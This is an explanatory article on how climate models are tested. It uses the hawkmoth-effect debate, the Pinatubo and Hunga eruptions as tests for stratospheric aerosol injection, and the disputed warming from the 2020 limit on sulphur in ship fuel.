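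Eos, a magazine of the American Geophysical Union, reports that the energy imbalance is now almost double what models predicted, probably because the Earth has become less reflective. If cleaner air caused that change, modellers may have supplied the wrong aerosol forcing, and the climate need not be more sensitive to carbon dioxide. The case for the hot models is stronger if clouds thinned because the planet warmed. Satellite totals alone cannot separate these causes. The hot models are therefore worth including when planning for bad outcomes, but the evidence does not yet show that they are the best ones.

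Aris overstates what the study implies for this century. The article adds 25% to a projected 2.6 °C of warming by 2100, giving 3.25 °C, but people have already caused about 1.4 °C of that warming. Adding 25% only to the remaining 1.2 °C gives a total of about 2.9 °C. The total could be higher if aerosols are offsetting more warming than scientists think.

### Can a tiny structural error ruin a projection?

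In 2014, the philosopher Roman Frigg and colleagues raised a more general doubt about such projections. In a chaotic system, a tiny error in the starting state can ruin a forecast, which is popularly called the butterfly effect. Frigg's team argued that a tiny error in the equations can do similar damage, which both critics and defenders of the argument call the hawkmoth effect. An ensemble can allow for uncertainty about the starting state, but if the equations are slightly wrong, its probabilities may be badly wrong.

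The team illustrated this with imaginary fish in a pond. A similar example shows how fast the error can grow. Let x be the fish population as a share of the most the pond can hold, and suppose the model and the real pond follow these rules:

Model: next x = 4x(1 − x)

Pond: next x = 4x(1 − x)(1 − 0.001x)

The two rules never differ by more than 0.1% in a single year. Starting both at 0.3 gives:

| Year | Model | Pond |
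|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.840 | 0.840 |
| 3 | 0.994 | 0.994 |
| 5 | 0.088 | 0.097 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.328 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.420 |

By the tenth year, the model predicts a nearly empty pond, but the real one is more than 40% full. Every climate model has structural errors far larger than 0.1%. Frigg and his co-authors mainly criticised detailed projections that give probabilities for local weather decades ahead, which governments might use to design drains or flood defences. They did not deny that people are warming the planet.

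The philosophers Eric Winsberg and William Goodwin replied in 2016 that the pond is a poor analogy for much of climate science. The pond forecaster wants to know the population in a particular year, whereas a climate projection usually estimates an average over decades and how a forcing changes it. In 2019, Winsberg and two other co-authors added that a few striking examples do not show that most systems behave this way. They found no theorem showing that small structural errors generally destroy forecasts faster than ordinary chaos does.

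The record of global average projections supports Winsberg's side. Models from the 1970s had huge structural errors, and some left out the ocean's slow response, yet most of their projections were useful for decades. The energy budget limits how far errors can grow, and the pond has no equivalent constraint. The record on regional detail gives more support to Frigg's caution. A planner using the 495 Pacific simulations would have given the observed trend a probability of between 0.2% and 4%. That failure does not demonstrate a hawkmoth effect, however, because the model error behind it may be large rather than tiny. Fifty years of fairly steady warming also cannot show how the models would perform near a tipping point.

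### Models that learn the climate from data

Some newer climate models replace some or all of the physical equations with patterns learned from data. These models may not conserve energy unless their designers require it, and their training data may include nothing like a much warmer world. In *ClimateBench2.0*, Watson-Parris, Balaji and colleagues (2025) proposed scoring physical, machine-learned and hybrid models on climates outside the recent range, including the last ice age and a warm period before it. They also plan to check whether each model conserves energy, water and carbon. These are better tests than another match with recent decades, although a model that simulates an ice age well could still be wrong about a hotter future. Weather forecasting already gives some reason for caution, because traditional models still "outperform AI" for extreme weather, according to an April 2026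 headline on Carbon Brief's *Climate modelling* page. Extreme weather is by definition rare in training data.

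## Volcanic eruptions as a test of plans to cool the planet

Warming projections take decades to check. A large volcanic eruption is a faster test, because it changes the Earth's energy balance within months and most of the effect is over in a few years. Eruptions are also the closest natural parallel to stratospheric aerosol injection, a proposal to cool the planet by releasing sulphur dioxide about 20 kilometres up, year after year, probably from aircraft. Nobody has done this on a scale that could affect the climate, so forecasts of its effects come from models, and eruptions are the main check on those models.

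### How sulphur dioxide cools the surface

A powerful eruption throws sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, the dry layer above the weather. The gas reacts with water and oxygen to form tiny droplets of sulphuric acid, which winds spread around the planet. No rain washes them out, so they stay up for a year or more. Lower down, where sulphur particles brighten clouds, the droplets would last only days or weeks.

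The droplets scatter sunlight back to space, which cools the surface. They also absorb some of the heat rising from below, which warms the stratosphere and offsets part of the surface cooling. Trenberth and Dai (2007) report that after Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines erupted in June 1991, the planet reflected up to 2.5 watts per square metre more sunlight over the next two years. According to *Global Cooling After the Eruption of Mount Pinatubo*, by Soden, Wetherald and colleagues, the loss of sunlight was nearly twice the reduction in heat escaping to space, so the planet lost energy overall.

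### The Pinatubo forecast

James Hansen's group at NASA forecast the cooling with the same climate model it had used for its 1988 warming scenarios. The group estimated the size of the disturbance from data shown at a meeting in Washington on 11 September 1991, three months after the eruption. *Potential climate impact of Mount Pinatubo eruption* (Hansen, Lacis and colleagues, 1992) predicted a strong but temporary break in global warming. In June 1992, The Christian Science Monitor's *`Acid Test' of Volcano-Climate Tie* reported that the forecast would be tested in a year or two.

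| | Forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest surface cooling | About 0.5 °C | About 0.5 °C |
| When it came | Late 1992 | September to November 1992 |
| Warming of the stratosphere | A few degrees, soon over | A few degrees, lasting longer |
| Return to record warmth | Later 1990s | Later 1990s |

The surface figures come from *A Pinatubo Climate Modeling Investigation* (Sato, Ruedy and colleagues, 1996), a review by Hansen's own group. In *The impact of Mount Pinatubo on world-wide temperatures*, Parker, Wilson and colleagues found similar cooling of up to 0.5 °C for some months in mid-1992.

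The forecast was less successful for particular places and seasons. Hansen's group had estimated how the cooling would affect the coming Soviet winter. But in early 1992 and again in early 1993, temperatures were about 0.4 °C higher than the model predicted, with the extra warmth over Asia and North America. Parker and colleagues attributed the warm winters to changes in atmospheric circulation. Sato and colleagues listed several possible causes, including the heated stratosphere, El Niño and chance, but could not determine which was responsible.

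The error in the stratosphere has a clearer explanation. Hansen's group based its droplet sizes on measurements made at one place after the 1982 eruption of El Chichón in Mexico. Those droplets shrank over about six months, whereas Pinatubo's grew for about a year and trapped heat for longer.

Pinatubo may also make the models look more accurate than they are. Sato and colleagues averaged the five eruptions that had dimmed sunlight most since about 1880 and found a peak cooling of 0.25 ± 0.1 °C. Models typically gave about 0.5 °C for eruptions in that range. Three of the five were smaller than Pinatubo and the older records are patchy, but the comparison suggests that models may somewhat overestimate volcanic cooling.

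### Testing a feedback inside the model

A model can produce a correct total from errors that cancel, as the woodland carbon budgets showed. Soden and colleagues therefore tested one process, the water vapour feedback, separately. Water vapour is a greenhouse gas, and cooler air holds less of it, so the drying should cause more cooling. The same positive feedback amplifies greenhouse warming.

The team ran a climate model for five years from January 1991, with and without Pinatubo's droplets. It then repeated the runs with the feedback switched off, so that changes in water vapour no longer affected the heat escaping to space. Between June 1991 and December 1995, the average cooling of the lower atmosphere was:

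| | Average cooling |
|---|---|
| Satellite measurements | 0.30 °C |
| Model with water vapour feedback | 0.31 °C |
| Model without it | 0.19 °C |

The water vapour feedback increased the cooling by about 60%. Satellites also recorded the drying, which peaked at a loss of about 3% of the atmosphere's water vapour, close to the model's figure. These measurements matter because another feedback, such as a change in clouds, could in principle have caused the extra cooling. The model's clouds were fixed, so the comparison did not test whether models represent cloud feedbacks correctly.

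### Hunga, an eruption full of water

The Hunga volcano in Tonga erupted under shallow seawater on 15 January 2022. It put about 146 million tonnes of water into the stratosphere, raising the total there by about 10%. Most of its sulphur dioxide stayed in the sea, and only 0.5 to 1 million tonnes reached the stratosphere, compared with 10 to 20 million from Pinatubo.

Several scientists expected a slight warming. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory said in *Tonga Eruption Blasted Unprecedented Amount of Water Into Stratosphere* (2022) that the water could temporarily warm the surface. Jenkins, Smith and colleagues calculated an initial forcing of +0.12 watts per square metre in *Tonga eruption increases chance of temporary surface temperature anomaly above 1.5 °C* (2023), and estimated that this raised the chance of at least one year above 1.5 °C between 2022 and 2026 from 50% to 57%. They left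 out the sulphur dioxide because there was so little of it. They knew that other calculations gave a net cooling, but thought those results were inconsistent with earlier eruptions of similar size.

Later assessments reversed the sign:

| Estimate | Forcing, watts per square metre |
|---|---|
| Jenkins and colleagues: water vapour only, just after the eruption | +0.12 |
| Quaglia and colleagues: average of five models, 2022–23 | −0.19 |
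| APARC: international assessment, 2022–23 | About −0.4 |

APARC's *The Hunga Volcanic Eruption Atmospheric Impacts Report* (2025), the work of more than 150 scientists, estimates that Hunga cooled the surface by about 0.05 °C, with an uncertainty of about half that amount. This change is too small to detect among the climate's natural fluctuations. The report also concludes that Hunga did not cause the record heat of 2023 and 2024. By most estimates, 2024 passed 1.5 °C of warming, but that is not evidence for the warming forecast, because the eruption had a slight cooling effect.

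The main mistake was treating the water and the sulphur separately. In *Multi-model analysis of the impact of water vapor on the radiative forcing*, Quaglia, Visioni and colleagues (2026) find that the water helped the droplets grow within weeks to a size that scatters sunlight efficiently, whereas Pinatubo's took about four months. A small amount of sulphur therefore reflected more sunlight than expected from its mass. The water's own greenhouse effect was close to zero, partly because the water was so high up and water vapour in the stratosphere has the most effect near the bottom of that layer.

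The two later estimates differ mainly in size, and the amount of sulphur dioxide assumed may explain much of the gap. Quaglia and colleagues used 0.5 million tonnes in their models, but some recent satellite estimates are nearly twice that. Quaglia and colleagues therefore say their global figures may be only about half the true values. Doubling −0.19 gives nearly −0.4.

### One pulse or decades of injection

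Pinatubo is a weaker test of sustained injection than its successful forecast suggests. The energy budget used for the warming projections shows why, once it includes the heat stored in the upper ocean:

C × dT/dt = F − kT

T is the change in surface temperature and F is the forcing. The number k, previously written λ + κ, is the extra heat lost to space and the deep ocean for each degree of warming. C is the heat needed to warm the upper ocean by one degree. If a constant forcing begins suddenly, the temperature change after t years is:

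T = (F/k) × (1 − e^(−kt/C))

When t is small, this is roughly Ft/C, which does not contain k. The early cooling mostly depends on how much heat the upper ocean holds, while k determines where the temperature ends up. Suppose C is 5 and an injection causes a forcing of −3 watts per square metre. Two models with different values of k then give:

| Cooling | k = 1.5 | k = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak, if the forcing lasts one year | 0.52 °C | 0.47 °C |
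| Average over 4.5 years, if the forcing lasts one year | 0.31 °C | 0.23 °C |
| Eventual, if the forcing continues | 2.0 °C | 1.2 °C |

The peaks differ by about 10%, a difference that natural fluctuations would hide, but the effects of a press perturbation differ by two-thirds. Sato and colleagues note that the short-term response to an eruption depends only weakly on the climate's long-term sensitivity. The years of recovery contain more information than the peak, which helps to explain why Soden and colleagues could detect the water vapour feedback.

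For the global average, operators could partly make up for this uncertainty by injecting more if the planet cooled less than expected over the first decade. They would need to know the direction and rough size of the effect, but not the exact value of k.

### What happens if the injections stop

Sulphur dioxide injection does not remove carbon dioxide, so the greenhouse forcing it offsets would keep growing. Suppose k = 2, C = 5 and injections have been offsetting 2 watts per square metre, which keeps the planet 1 °C cooler. If they stop and the droplets disappear at once, the equation gives a rebound of 0.33 °C in the first year and 0.86 °C within five years. At the recent rate of 0.23 °C per decade, the planet would take almost 40 years to warm by 0.86 °C.

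Full climate models also predict a rapid rebound in temperature. The Geoengineering Model Intercomparison Project ran the same experiment in 11 models, dimming the sun for 50 years to balance rising carbon dioxide and then restoring it. All 11 predicted rapid warming once the dimming ended, fastest over land and at high latitudes. Their predictions of where rainfall would change differed much more.

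Injected droplets take a year or more to fall out of the stratosphere, so operators who resumed injections within months could avoid most of the rebound in warming. A gradual phase-out would spread the warming over decades. The danger comes from a long, unplanned stop, for example during a war, and it grows with the amount of warming the injections are offsetting.

### Larger droplets reflect less sunlight per tonne

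Sulphur from an eruption mostly forms new droplets, because the air it enters is fairly clean. With continuous injection, much of the sulphur would instead condense on existing droplets and make them larger. Once droplets pass the best size for scattering light, further growth means each tonne of sulphur scatters less. If their radius doubles, the same mass of liquid makes an eighth as many droplets, and each blocks four times as much light, so together they block half as much. Larger droplets also fall out of the air faster.

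Suppose that doubling the amount of sulphur injected each year makes the droplets 20% wider, and that this cuts both the light blocked per tonne and the time the sulphur stays up by a factor of 1.2. The cooling then rises by a factor of 2 / (1.2 × 1.2) = 1.39, or only 39%. The 20% is invented, and models give different values for the real figure because they represent droplet growth differently.

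Hunga provided a way to measure part of that disagreement. Quaglia and colleagues compared five models in a coordinated experiment, with nearly the same mass of sulphur dioxide and water in each. The forcing under clear skies was:

| Region | Average of the models | Standard deviation between models |
|---|---|---|
| Whole planet | −0.19 | 0.06 |
| Equator to 60° south | −0.35 | 0.12 |
| 60° to 90° south | −0.26 | 0.23 |

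The models differed by about a third for the whole planet, and by almost as much as the effect itself around Antarctica. The modellers had steered the simulated winds and temperatures towards those observed in 2022 and 2023. Someone forecasting a future injection would not know the winds in advance, so the models would probably differ more on regional effects.

Two of the models, run with freely changing winds, gave very similar forcing at the top of the atmosphere although their droplet layers behaved differently. In one, the layer began to thin after two months, while in the other it peaked after three months and stayed thick for another six. Quaglia and colleagues suspect that differences in water vapour and ozone offset this difference. Agreement of this kind would be poor evidence about a cooling programme with a different mixture of gases. APARC reports that simulated droplets tend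 to shrink sooner than the real droplets from Hunga did, and calls droplet modelling a continuing challenge.

### A warmer stratosphere, less rain and uneven effects

Pinatubo's droplets warmed the stratosphere for about two years, but continuous injection would keep it warm for decades. Warming the stratosphere could shift the winds that influence winter weather, and may have contributed to the warm winters that Hansen's group did not predict. Sustained warming would also let more water vapour rise into the stratosphere from below. The Hunga eruption cannot be used to test these effects, because its water vapour cooled the global stratosphere by 0.5 to 1 °C.

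Rainfall also responds differently to sunlight and to carbon dioxide, so injection cannot restore both temperature and rainfall to their old levels. When vapour condenses into rain, it releases heat that the atmosphere must radiate away. Extra carbon dioxide makes this harder, which slightly reduces rainfall until the planet warms. To illustrate with round numbers, suppose doubled carbon dioxide warms the planet by 3 °C, each degree adds 2% to global rainfall, and the gas itself removes 2%. Rainfall then rises by 4%. Dimming the sun enough to cancel all the warming removes 6%, leaving rainfall 2% below its original level. Cancelling two-thirds of the warming would return average rainfall to its original level but leave the planet 1 °C warmer.

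Trenberth and Dai examined rainfall after the Pinatubo eruption as a guide to the effects of plans to cool the planet. They found a substantial drop in rainfall over land and a record drop in river flow into the ocean in the year from October 1991, and warned that deliberate cooling could cause drought. An El Niño, which also tends to dry the land, was under way at the time, so it is harder to tell how much of the drop the eruption caused. Sudden dimming of sunlight may also affect rain over land differently from gradual dimming.

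In one model in Quaglia's study, the Hunga eruption pushed the tropical Pacific towards La Niña, the cool counterpart of El Niño, in 2022–23 and towards El Niño in 2025. If deliberate injection had a similar effect, it would change rainfall far beyond the Pacific. But climate models reproduce recent trends in the tropical Pacific poorly, so their forecasts for this region deserve less trust than their forecasts of global averages.

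### How much confidence do the eruptions justify?

There are strong reasons to expect that a deliberate sulphur release would cool the planet. Large eruptions have repeatedly done so, the physics is well understood, and Hansen's group predicted the size and timing of Pinatubo's cooling before it peaked. Even Hunga, which also released a large amount of water vapour, had a net cooling effect. Early estimates of its effect were wrong because they left out the sulphur, but a deliberate programme would measure the sulphur it released. It is less certain how much cooling each tonne would bring once the droplets became crowded, though operators could adjust for this over time.

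There are also strong reasons to doubt predictions for particular regions. Alan Robock, who worked on the water vapour test, and three colleagues argued in *Science* in 2010 that nobody can test the full system without deploying it. Researchers have to study droplet growth inside an existing droplet cloud, which will not stay in one place. The weather varies so much that the climate's response would show only under a large forcing kept up for about a decade.

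A rough calculation supports the argument about weather. Suppose a region's yearly average varies from year to year with a standard deviation of s, and injection changes it by d. To make the change twice as large as its typical error, researchers need about n years of data before the injections start and n years after, where:

n = 8 × (s/d)²

| Quantity | Year-to-year variation | Change to detect | Years needed before and after |
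|---|---|---|---|
| Regional temperature | 0.5 °C | 0.5 °C | 8 |
| Regional temperature | 0.5 °C | 0.1 °C | 200 |
| Regional rainfall | 15% | 5% | 72 |

The calculation treats each year as independent and ignores other causes of change, including rising greenhouse gases, so detection would be harder in practice. A government might have to run a programme for decades before it could tell whether the injections had caused a drought. By then, stopping suddenly could cause a large rebound in temperature.

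Models provide some information about regional effects. For example, they predict with some consistency that the rapid warming after a cooling program stopped would be greatest over land and at high latitudes. But eruptions have been too few and too brief to show which models are right about rainfall in a particular country.

### What small field trials could settle

Small trials could reduce the uncertainty about droplets, but not about regional climate. Researchers could release a little sulphur dioxide from a balloon or aircraft and measure how fast droplets form, how large they become and how the plume spreads in the first hours or days. This would test the equations for early droplet growth. It would be a weaker test of the effects of crowding, because a small plume soon thins out.

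The Hunga eruption put at least half a million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, and although satellites tracked it closely, nobody could detect the surface cooling. A trial that released a few tonnes would be far too small to test the climate's response and would have no measurable effect on rainfall anywhere.

Modellers may learn more from the next large eruption than from small trials, particularly if several groups publish forecasts of droplet size, regional temperature and rainfall within months, as Hansen's group did for global temperature. They would need good measurements to score those forecasts. APARC warns that satellite cancellations and a lack of replacements would leave scientists with far fewer of the observations they relied on after Hunga, especially of water vapour at different heights. The same gaps would make it harder to monitor a deliberate injection.

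## Cleaner ship fuel: an intervention whose warming effect is still disputed

Sulphur pollution near the surface also cools the planet, even though rain soon washes it out. On 1 January 2020, the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, lowered the limit on sulphur in marine fuel from 3.5% to 0.5% to protect public health. Ships' sulphur dioxide emissions fell by about 80%. Jordan and Henry estimate in *IMO2020 Regulations Accelerate Global Warming by up to 3 Years in UKESM1* that this cut was roughly a tenth of all human sulphur dioxide emissions.

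Less sulphur in ship fuel means less cooling, so the rule was also an unplanned test of climate models. It caused a sudden, lasting change with a known starting date. Almost seven years later, estimates of its radiative forcing still range from less than 0.1 to about 0.4 watts per square metre.

### How ship exhaust brightens clouds

Ship engines release sulphur dioxide and some sulphate particles, and much of the sulphur dioxide later turns into sulphate. The particles reflect some sunlight directly, but in most models their larger effect is on low clouds over the ocean. Cloud droplets form on these particles, so when there are more particles, the same amount of water forms more and smaller droplets, which have a larger total surface area and reflect more light. Satellite images sometimes show the result as ship tracks, which are bright lines in the cloud along a ship's route.

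If the amount of water in a cloud stays the same, a standard approximation gives the change in A, the share of sunlight that it reflects:

change in A = A(1 − A)/3 × relative change in the number of droplets

In Jordan and Henry's simulations, the fuel rule reduces the number of cloud droplets over the North Atlantic by about 5%. A cloud that reflected 50% of the sunlight would then reflect about 49.6%. If the cloud receives an average of 300 watts of sunlight per square metre, it would let through another 1.25 watts per square metre, about a third of the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide. The global average is much smaller, because few places have both busy shipping and persistent low cloud.

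However, the amount of water in the cloud also changes. Small droplets merge into raindrops less easily, so a polluted cloud may last longer and cover more sea. The droplets also evaporate more readily when dry air mixes in from above, which thins the cloud. The balance between these effects is hard to model.

### Estimates from before the rule

Modellers began estimating the effect of a 0.5% sulphur limit more than ten years before it came into force. Smith, Henry and colleagues list the results in a 2026 preprint, *Recent Modelling Studies Systematically Underestimate the Warming from IMO2020 Shipping Regulations*. Lauer and colleagues (2009) calculated a forcing of about 0.3 watts per square metre, Partanen and colleagues (2013) 0.33, Jin and colleagues (2018) about 0.2, Sofiev and colleagues (2018) 0.07, and Bilsback and colleagues (2020) 0.03.

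All of these studies predicted warming, but the highest figure is about 12 times the lowest. Some of the gap comes from different assumptions about the size of the cut. Partanen's team assumed a cut of 11 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year, while recent inventories suggest about 8 million. The two lowest estimates also left out changes in the water content and extent of clouds.

### The estimates converge

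The highest estimate published after the rule took effect came from Yuan and colleagues (2024), who reported a forcing of 0.2 watts per square metre and an eventual warming of 0.17 °C. Watson-Parris, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) point out in *Surface temperature effects of recent reductions in shipping SO2 emissions* that the 0.2 is an average over the ocean only. The ocean covers about 70% of the planet, so the global average is 0.14. Yuan's team had combined the ocean average with a temperature response meant for a global average. Correcting this lowers the eventual warming to 0.12 °C.

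The other climate-model estimates from 2024 range from 0.065 to 0.15. By November, several methods had converged on about 0.1, according to Mongabay's *Shipping emissions reduction sheds light on marine cloud geoengineering* (2024).

Watson-Parris and colleagues then simulated the effect on temperature by running one climate model, CESM2, 18 times with ship emissions cut by 80% from 2020. They compared each run with a matching run without the cut. The runs started from El Niño, La Niña and neutral conditions. Average warming over 2020–2040 was 0.03 °C, with a reported range of −0.09 to 0.19 °C.

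That range seems to describe how much the individual pairs of runs differ, not how precisely the 18 pairs determine the average, so the fact that it includes zero doesn't show whether the average effect could be zero. Given this scatter, the average has a typical error of about 0.02 °C, so the model's average response probably lies between about −0.01 and 0.07 °C. The average is the model's forecast of the rule's effect. The wider range shows why nobody could expect to see that effect on the real planet, which provides only a single run.

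Small ensembles can mislead when an effect is this weak. Watson-Parris and colleagues could get an average warming or cooling of 0.05 °C, depending on which ten of their 18 pairs of runs they picked. Quaglia and Visioni (2024) had used ten runs of the same model and reported 0.2 °C of warming by 2030. Much of the apparent conflict between the two studies comes from the choice of year, since the effect in the 18 pairs also peaks around then, at 0.16 °C in 2029. It fades later partly because ship emissions also fall in the runs without the rule. Jordan and Henry, with 16 pairs of runs of a different model, found an average warming of 0.046 °C for 2020–2029.

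### Changing only the particles

A box in a global climate model can be more than 100 kilometres wide, which is too large to show a single ship's exhaust. Modellers therefore have to specify how much of the sulphur starts out as sulphate particles and how big those particles are. Most models use a share of 2.5%, which a modelling project chose in the early 2000s for all sources of sulphur. In UKESM1.1, the model that Smith and colleagues used, half of this sulphate goes into particles 150 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) wide and half into particles ten times as wide.

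Measurements of real exhaust suggest otherwise. Most of the particles are less than 90 nanometres wide. Between 2.4% and 5% of the sulphur is already sulphate when it leaves the ship, and aircraft have measured more than 10% within half an hour. Smith and colleagues changed these assumptions for ships only, keeping the same cut in emissions:

| Share of sulphur emitted as sulphate | Particle width | Forcing, watts per square metre |
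|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 150 and 1,500 nm (the default) | 0.10 |
| 2.5% | 88 nm | 0.26 |
| 2.5% | 60 nm | 0.19 |
| 2.5% | 44 nm | 0.31 |
| 10% | 60 nm | 0.41 |

The forcing rises because a given mass of sulphate forms far more particles when they are smaller. The number is proportional to 1/width³, so the same mass forms (150/60)³, or about 16, times as many 60-nanometre particles as 150-nanometre ones. The default puts only half the mass into 150-nanometre particles and the rest into very large ones that add almost nothing to the count, so moving all of it to 60 nanometres multiplies the total by about 31.

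The forcing rises much less than that, because most of the sulphur still starts out as gas and some small particles never form droplets. The 88-nanometre result is out of order, probably because of random variation between runs. Releasing the exhaust higher up, at the height hot plumes reach, also seemed to increase the forcing, but not by a statistically significant amount.

### Why ten similar answers can count as one

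Smith and colleagues found that eight of the ten global climate model estimates published since 2018 are based on the same number of particles per tonne of sulphur, which they traced to a single 2005 paper. The developers of CESM2's particle scheme chose a particle size that would reproduce that number. The other two estimates rest on similar assumptions. Agreement between these models is therefore weak evidence that the number is right.

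The effect of a shared error is easy to calculate. Suppose each of n models has its own independent error, typically of size s, and all of them also share an error of typical size b. Then:

typical error of the average = √(b² + s²/n)

With ten models, s = 0.03 and b = 0.10, the models differ by only about 0.03. Someone who assumed they were independent would expect their average to be wrong by about 0.01, but its typical error is 0.10. Adding more models of the same kind would barely reduce it.

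The older, higher estimates from Lauer's and Partanen's teams agree near 0.3, but both teams assumed small particles, so their agreement is not independent confirmation either. It is more persuasive that one model can come close to both groups when only the particles change. With 44-nanometre particles, it gives 0.31, almost the same as Lauer's result for 30-nanometre particles. With Partanen's 88 nanometres, it gives 0.26, close to the 0.24 obtained by scaling Partanen's 0.33 down to the smaller cut in emissions.

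### The referees' objections

Three referees publicly reviewed the preprint by Smith and colleagues in May and June 2026, and the researchers posted replies in September. All three found the study useful, but two thought its conclusions were overstated. One of them objected that a claim about all recent studies rested on a single model. Peters and colleagues had found a similar sensitivity to particle size in another model in 2012, so the objection applies mainly to the exact numbers, which probably vary from model to model.

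The third referee, Robert Wood of the University of Washington, thought the paper almost ready to publish but questioned how the model treats exhaust. The model spreads the particles through a whole grid box at once. A real plume widens by about 2 kilometres an hour, so it needs about two days to fill the box. During that time, the crowded particles can collide and merge, which leaves fewer to form droplets. The highest estimate may also count too many particles because it treats 10% of the sulphur as new small particles, although some of the sulphate that forms in a plume may instead condense on existing ones.

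Wood also pointed out that the model's clouds may respond in the wrong direction. In the model, removing pollution reduces the clouds' water content, which adds to the warming. But Diamond and colleagues (2020) found that clouds in a polluted shipping corridor contained less water than cleaner clouds. If that is typical, the model exaggerates the rule's effect.

The main criticism of the earlier studies still holds despite these objections. The default particles do not match measured exhaust, and the choice of particles affects the results. But the objections do make 0.41 look more like the result of one set of assumptions than a best estimate.

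### What the forcings mean in degrees

Watson-Parris and colleagues describe a simple way to convert a forcing into warming:

eventual warming = forcing × S / 3.9

S is the eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide, likely between 2.5 and 4 °C, and 3.9 is a recent estimate of the forcing from that doubling. About two-thirds of the warming should appear within seven years. Applied to both ends of Smith's range, this gives:

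| Forcing | Warming after about seven years | Eventual warming |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.04–0.07 °C | 0.06–0.10 °C |
| 0.41 | 0.18–0.28 °C | 0.26–0.42 °C |

The lower forcing eventually adds about as much warming as three or four years at the recent rate of 0.23 °C per decade, and the higher one adds more than a decade's worth. The conversion assumes that the planet responds to cleaner air over shipping lanes as it does to carbon dioxide, which may not be true. It also assumes that the cut is permanent and would never have happened without the rule. If governments would have cleaned up shipping later anyway, the rule only brought some of this warming forward.

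### Why measurements have not settled it

Cloud brightness varies so much with the weather that Graham Feingold of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, quoted by Mongabay, compares finding the rule's effect to looking for a needle in a haystack. Feingold, Zhang, Chen and colleagues tried to remove the weather's influence in *Radiative forcing from the 2020 shipping fuel regulation*. They trained neural networks on data from 2003 to 2018 to predict low clouds from eight weather variables. They then applied the networks to the weather of 2020–2022 to estimate what low clouds would have been like without the rule. The real clouds reflected less sunlight than predicted.

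The team studied three cloudy regions that cover only about 4% of the planet, yet these alone contributed 0.074 watts per square metre to the global average. If that is right, a global total near 0.1 leaves little for all the other shipping lanes. Smith and colleagues compared the regional results with two of their own experiments, in watts per square metre:

| Region | Satellite-based estimate | Default particles | 60 nm particles, 10% share |
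|---|---|---|---|
| North-east Pacific | 2.29 | 0.13 | 0.90 |
| South-east Pacific | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| South-east Atlantic | 2.39 | 0.06 | 0.99 |

With the default particles, the model's effect is too small by a factor of about 4 to 40. Even the highest run gives about half the satellite figure. This seems to favour the higher forcing, but the neural networks account only for the weather. If anything else dimmed the clouds after 2018, the method's estimate of the rule's effect would include that dimming.

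One shipping lane in the south-east Atlantic offers a better comparison, because the wind blows along it and keeps most of the exhaust inside, so the clouds on either side serve as a rough control. Diamond (2023) estimated that the rule caused a forcing of about 0.5 watts per square metre there over the year. This lies between the default model's 0.13 and the highest run's 1.3. The estimate is probably too low, because it leaves out changes in cloud water and extent, and because some exhaust reaches the control area.

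Comparisons of satellite data from before and after 2020 are less informative, partly because clouds were already dimming. Jordan and Henry cite research that attributes more than half of the decline in reflected sunlight between 2001 and 2019 to falling particle pollution. Warmer seas can also thin low clouds, which is a feedback rather than part of the forcing. James Hansen, whose group forecast the Pinatubo cooling, argued with colleagues in 2025 that observations imply a forcing of about 0.5 from the rule. Critics think this figure may include such feedbacks.

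China's pollution cuts are the largest complication in judging how much cleaner ship fuel has warmed the planet. Samset, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *East Asian aerosol cleanup has likely contributed to the recent acceleration*, report that annual sulphur dioxide emissions from East Asia, mainly China, have fallen by about 20 million tonnes since around 2010, more than twice the reduction from ships. In eight climate models with ten runs each, a cut of that size warmed the planet by 0.07 ± 0.05 °C. One model showed slight cooling, and another showed 0.15 °C of warming. According to Bernstein (2025), in *Cleaner East Asian air unmasks a much hotter planet*, the cleanup accounts for most of the acceleration in warming since 2010.

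Much of the simulated warming from China's cleanup is over the North Pacific, where there are also many ships. Satellite measurements of dimmer clouds there cannot show whether the drop in sulphur came from China or from ships.

### The heat of 2023 and 2024

The average global temperature rose by about 0.3 °C between 2022 and 2023, far more than most scientists expected, and 2024 was also exceptionally hot. Farago, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Quantification of the influence of anthropogenic and natural factors*, estimated the contributions with a statistical model trained on temperatures from 1850 to 2019:

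| Candidate cause | Contribution to the rise from 2022 to 2023 | Share of 0.3 °C |
|---|---|---|
| El Niño replacing La Niña | 0.092 °C | 31% |
| Indian Ocean Dipole, in which the west of that ocean becomes unusually warm relative to the east | 0.075 °C | 25% |
| Unusually warm North Atlantic | 0.070 °C | 23% |
| Sun brightening over its 11-year cycle | 0.025 °C | 8% |

Farago and colleagues calculated that the shipping rule would have caused 0.028 °C of warming by the end of 2024 if the forcing is 0.1 W/m², and 0.043 °C if it is 0.15 W/m². These figures measure warming since 2020, so they do not belong in the same column as the other estimates. If warming is proportional to forcing, a forcing of 0.41 W/m² would have caused about 0.11 °C by the same date.

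The rule's share of the sudden jump must be smaller, because a constant forcing warms the planet gradually. With k = 2 and C = 5, the equation used for volcanic eruptions gives a warming of about 0.006 °C between mid-2022 and mid-2023 for a forcing of 0.10, and 0.025 °C for 0.41, which is between 2% and 8% of the jump. China's cleanup also raised the temperature from which the jump began, but it cannot explain why the jump came in 2023. The Hunga eruption, which was also proposed early on as a cause, had a slight cooling effect.

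The shares in the table are not fully separate. The North Atlantic is part of the global average, so attributing heat to it identifies where the heat was as much as what caused it. Farago and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the region's warmth was a natural fluctuation or a response to an outside influence. The shipping rule is one possible influence, since models simulate some of its strongest effects there. Some of the 23% may therefore be due to the rule.

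However, the timing fits poorly. In the simulations by Watson-Parris and colleagues, a small part of the North Atlantic warms by about 0.2 °C, but this is clear only in the 20-year average. They found no reliable warming anywhere in the first five years.

The planet also reflected a record low amount of sunlight in 2023. Jordan and Henry found that the rule made such a low more likely, although simulations without the rule also produced lows of that size. According to Plymouth Marine Laboratory's (2024) report on a study by Gettelman and colleagues, the modelled effect of cleaner fuel explains only a fraction of recent cloud changes. Mingxi Yang, who worked on the study, thinks its estimate may be too low. Smith's higher forcing would explain more of the cloud changes and would greatly affect temperatures in the 2030s, but most of the jump in 2023 would still have other causes.

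## The Atlantic overturning circulation: forecasting a collapse no one has observed

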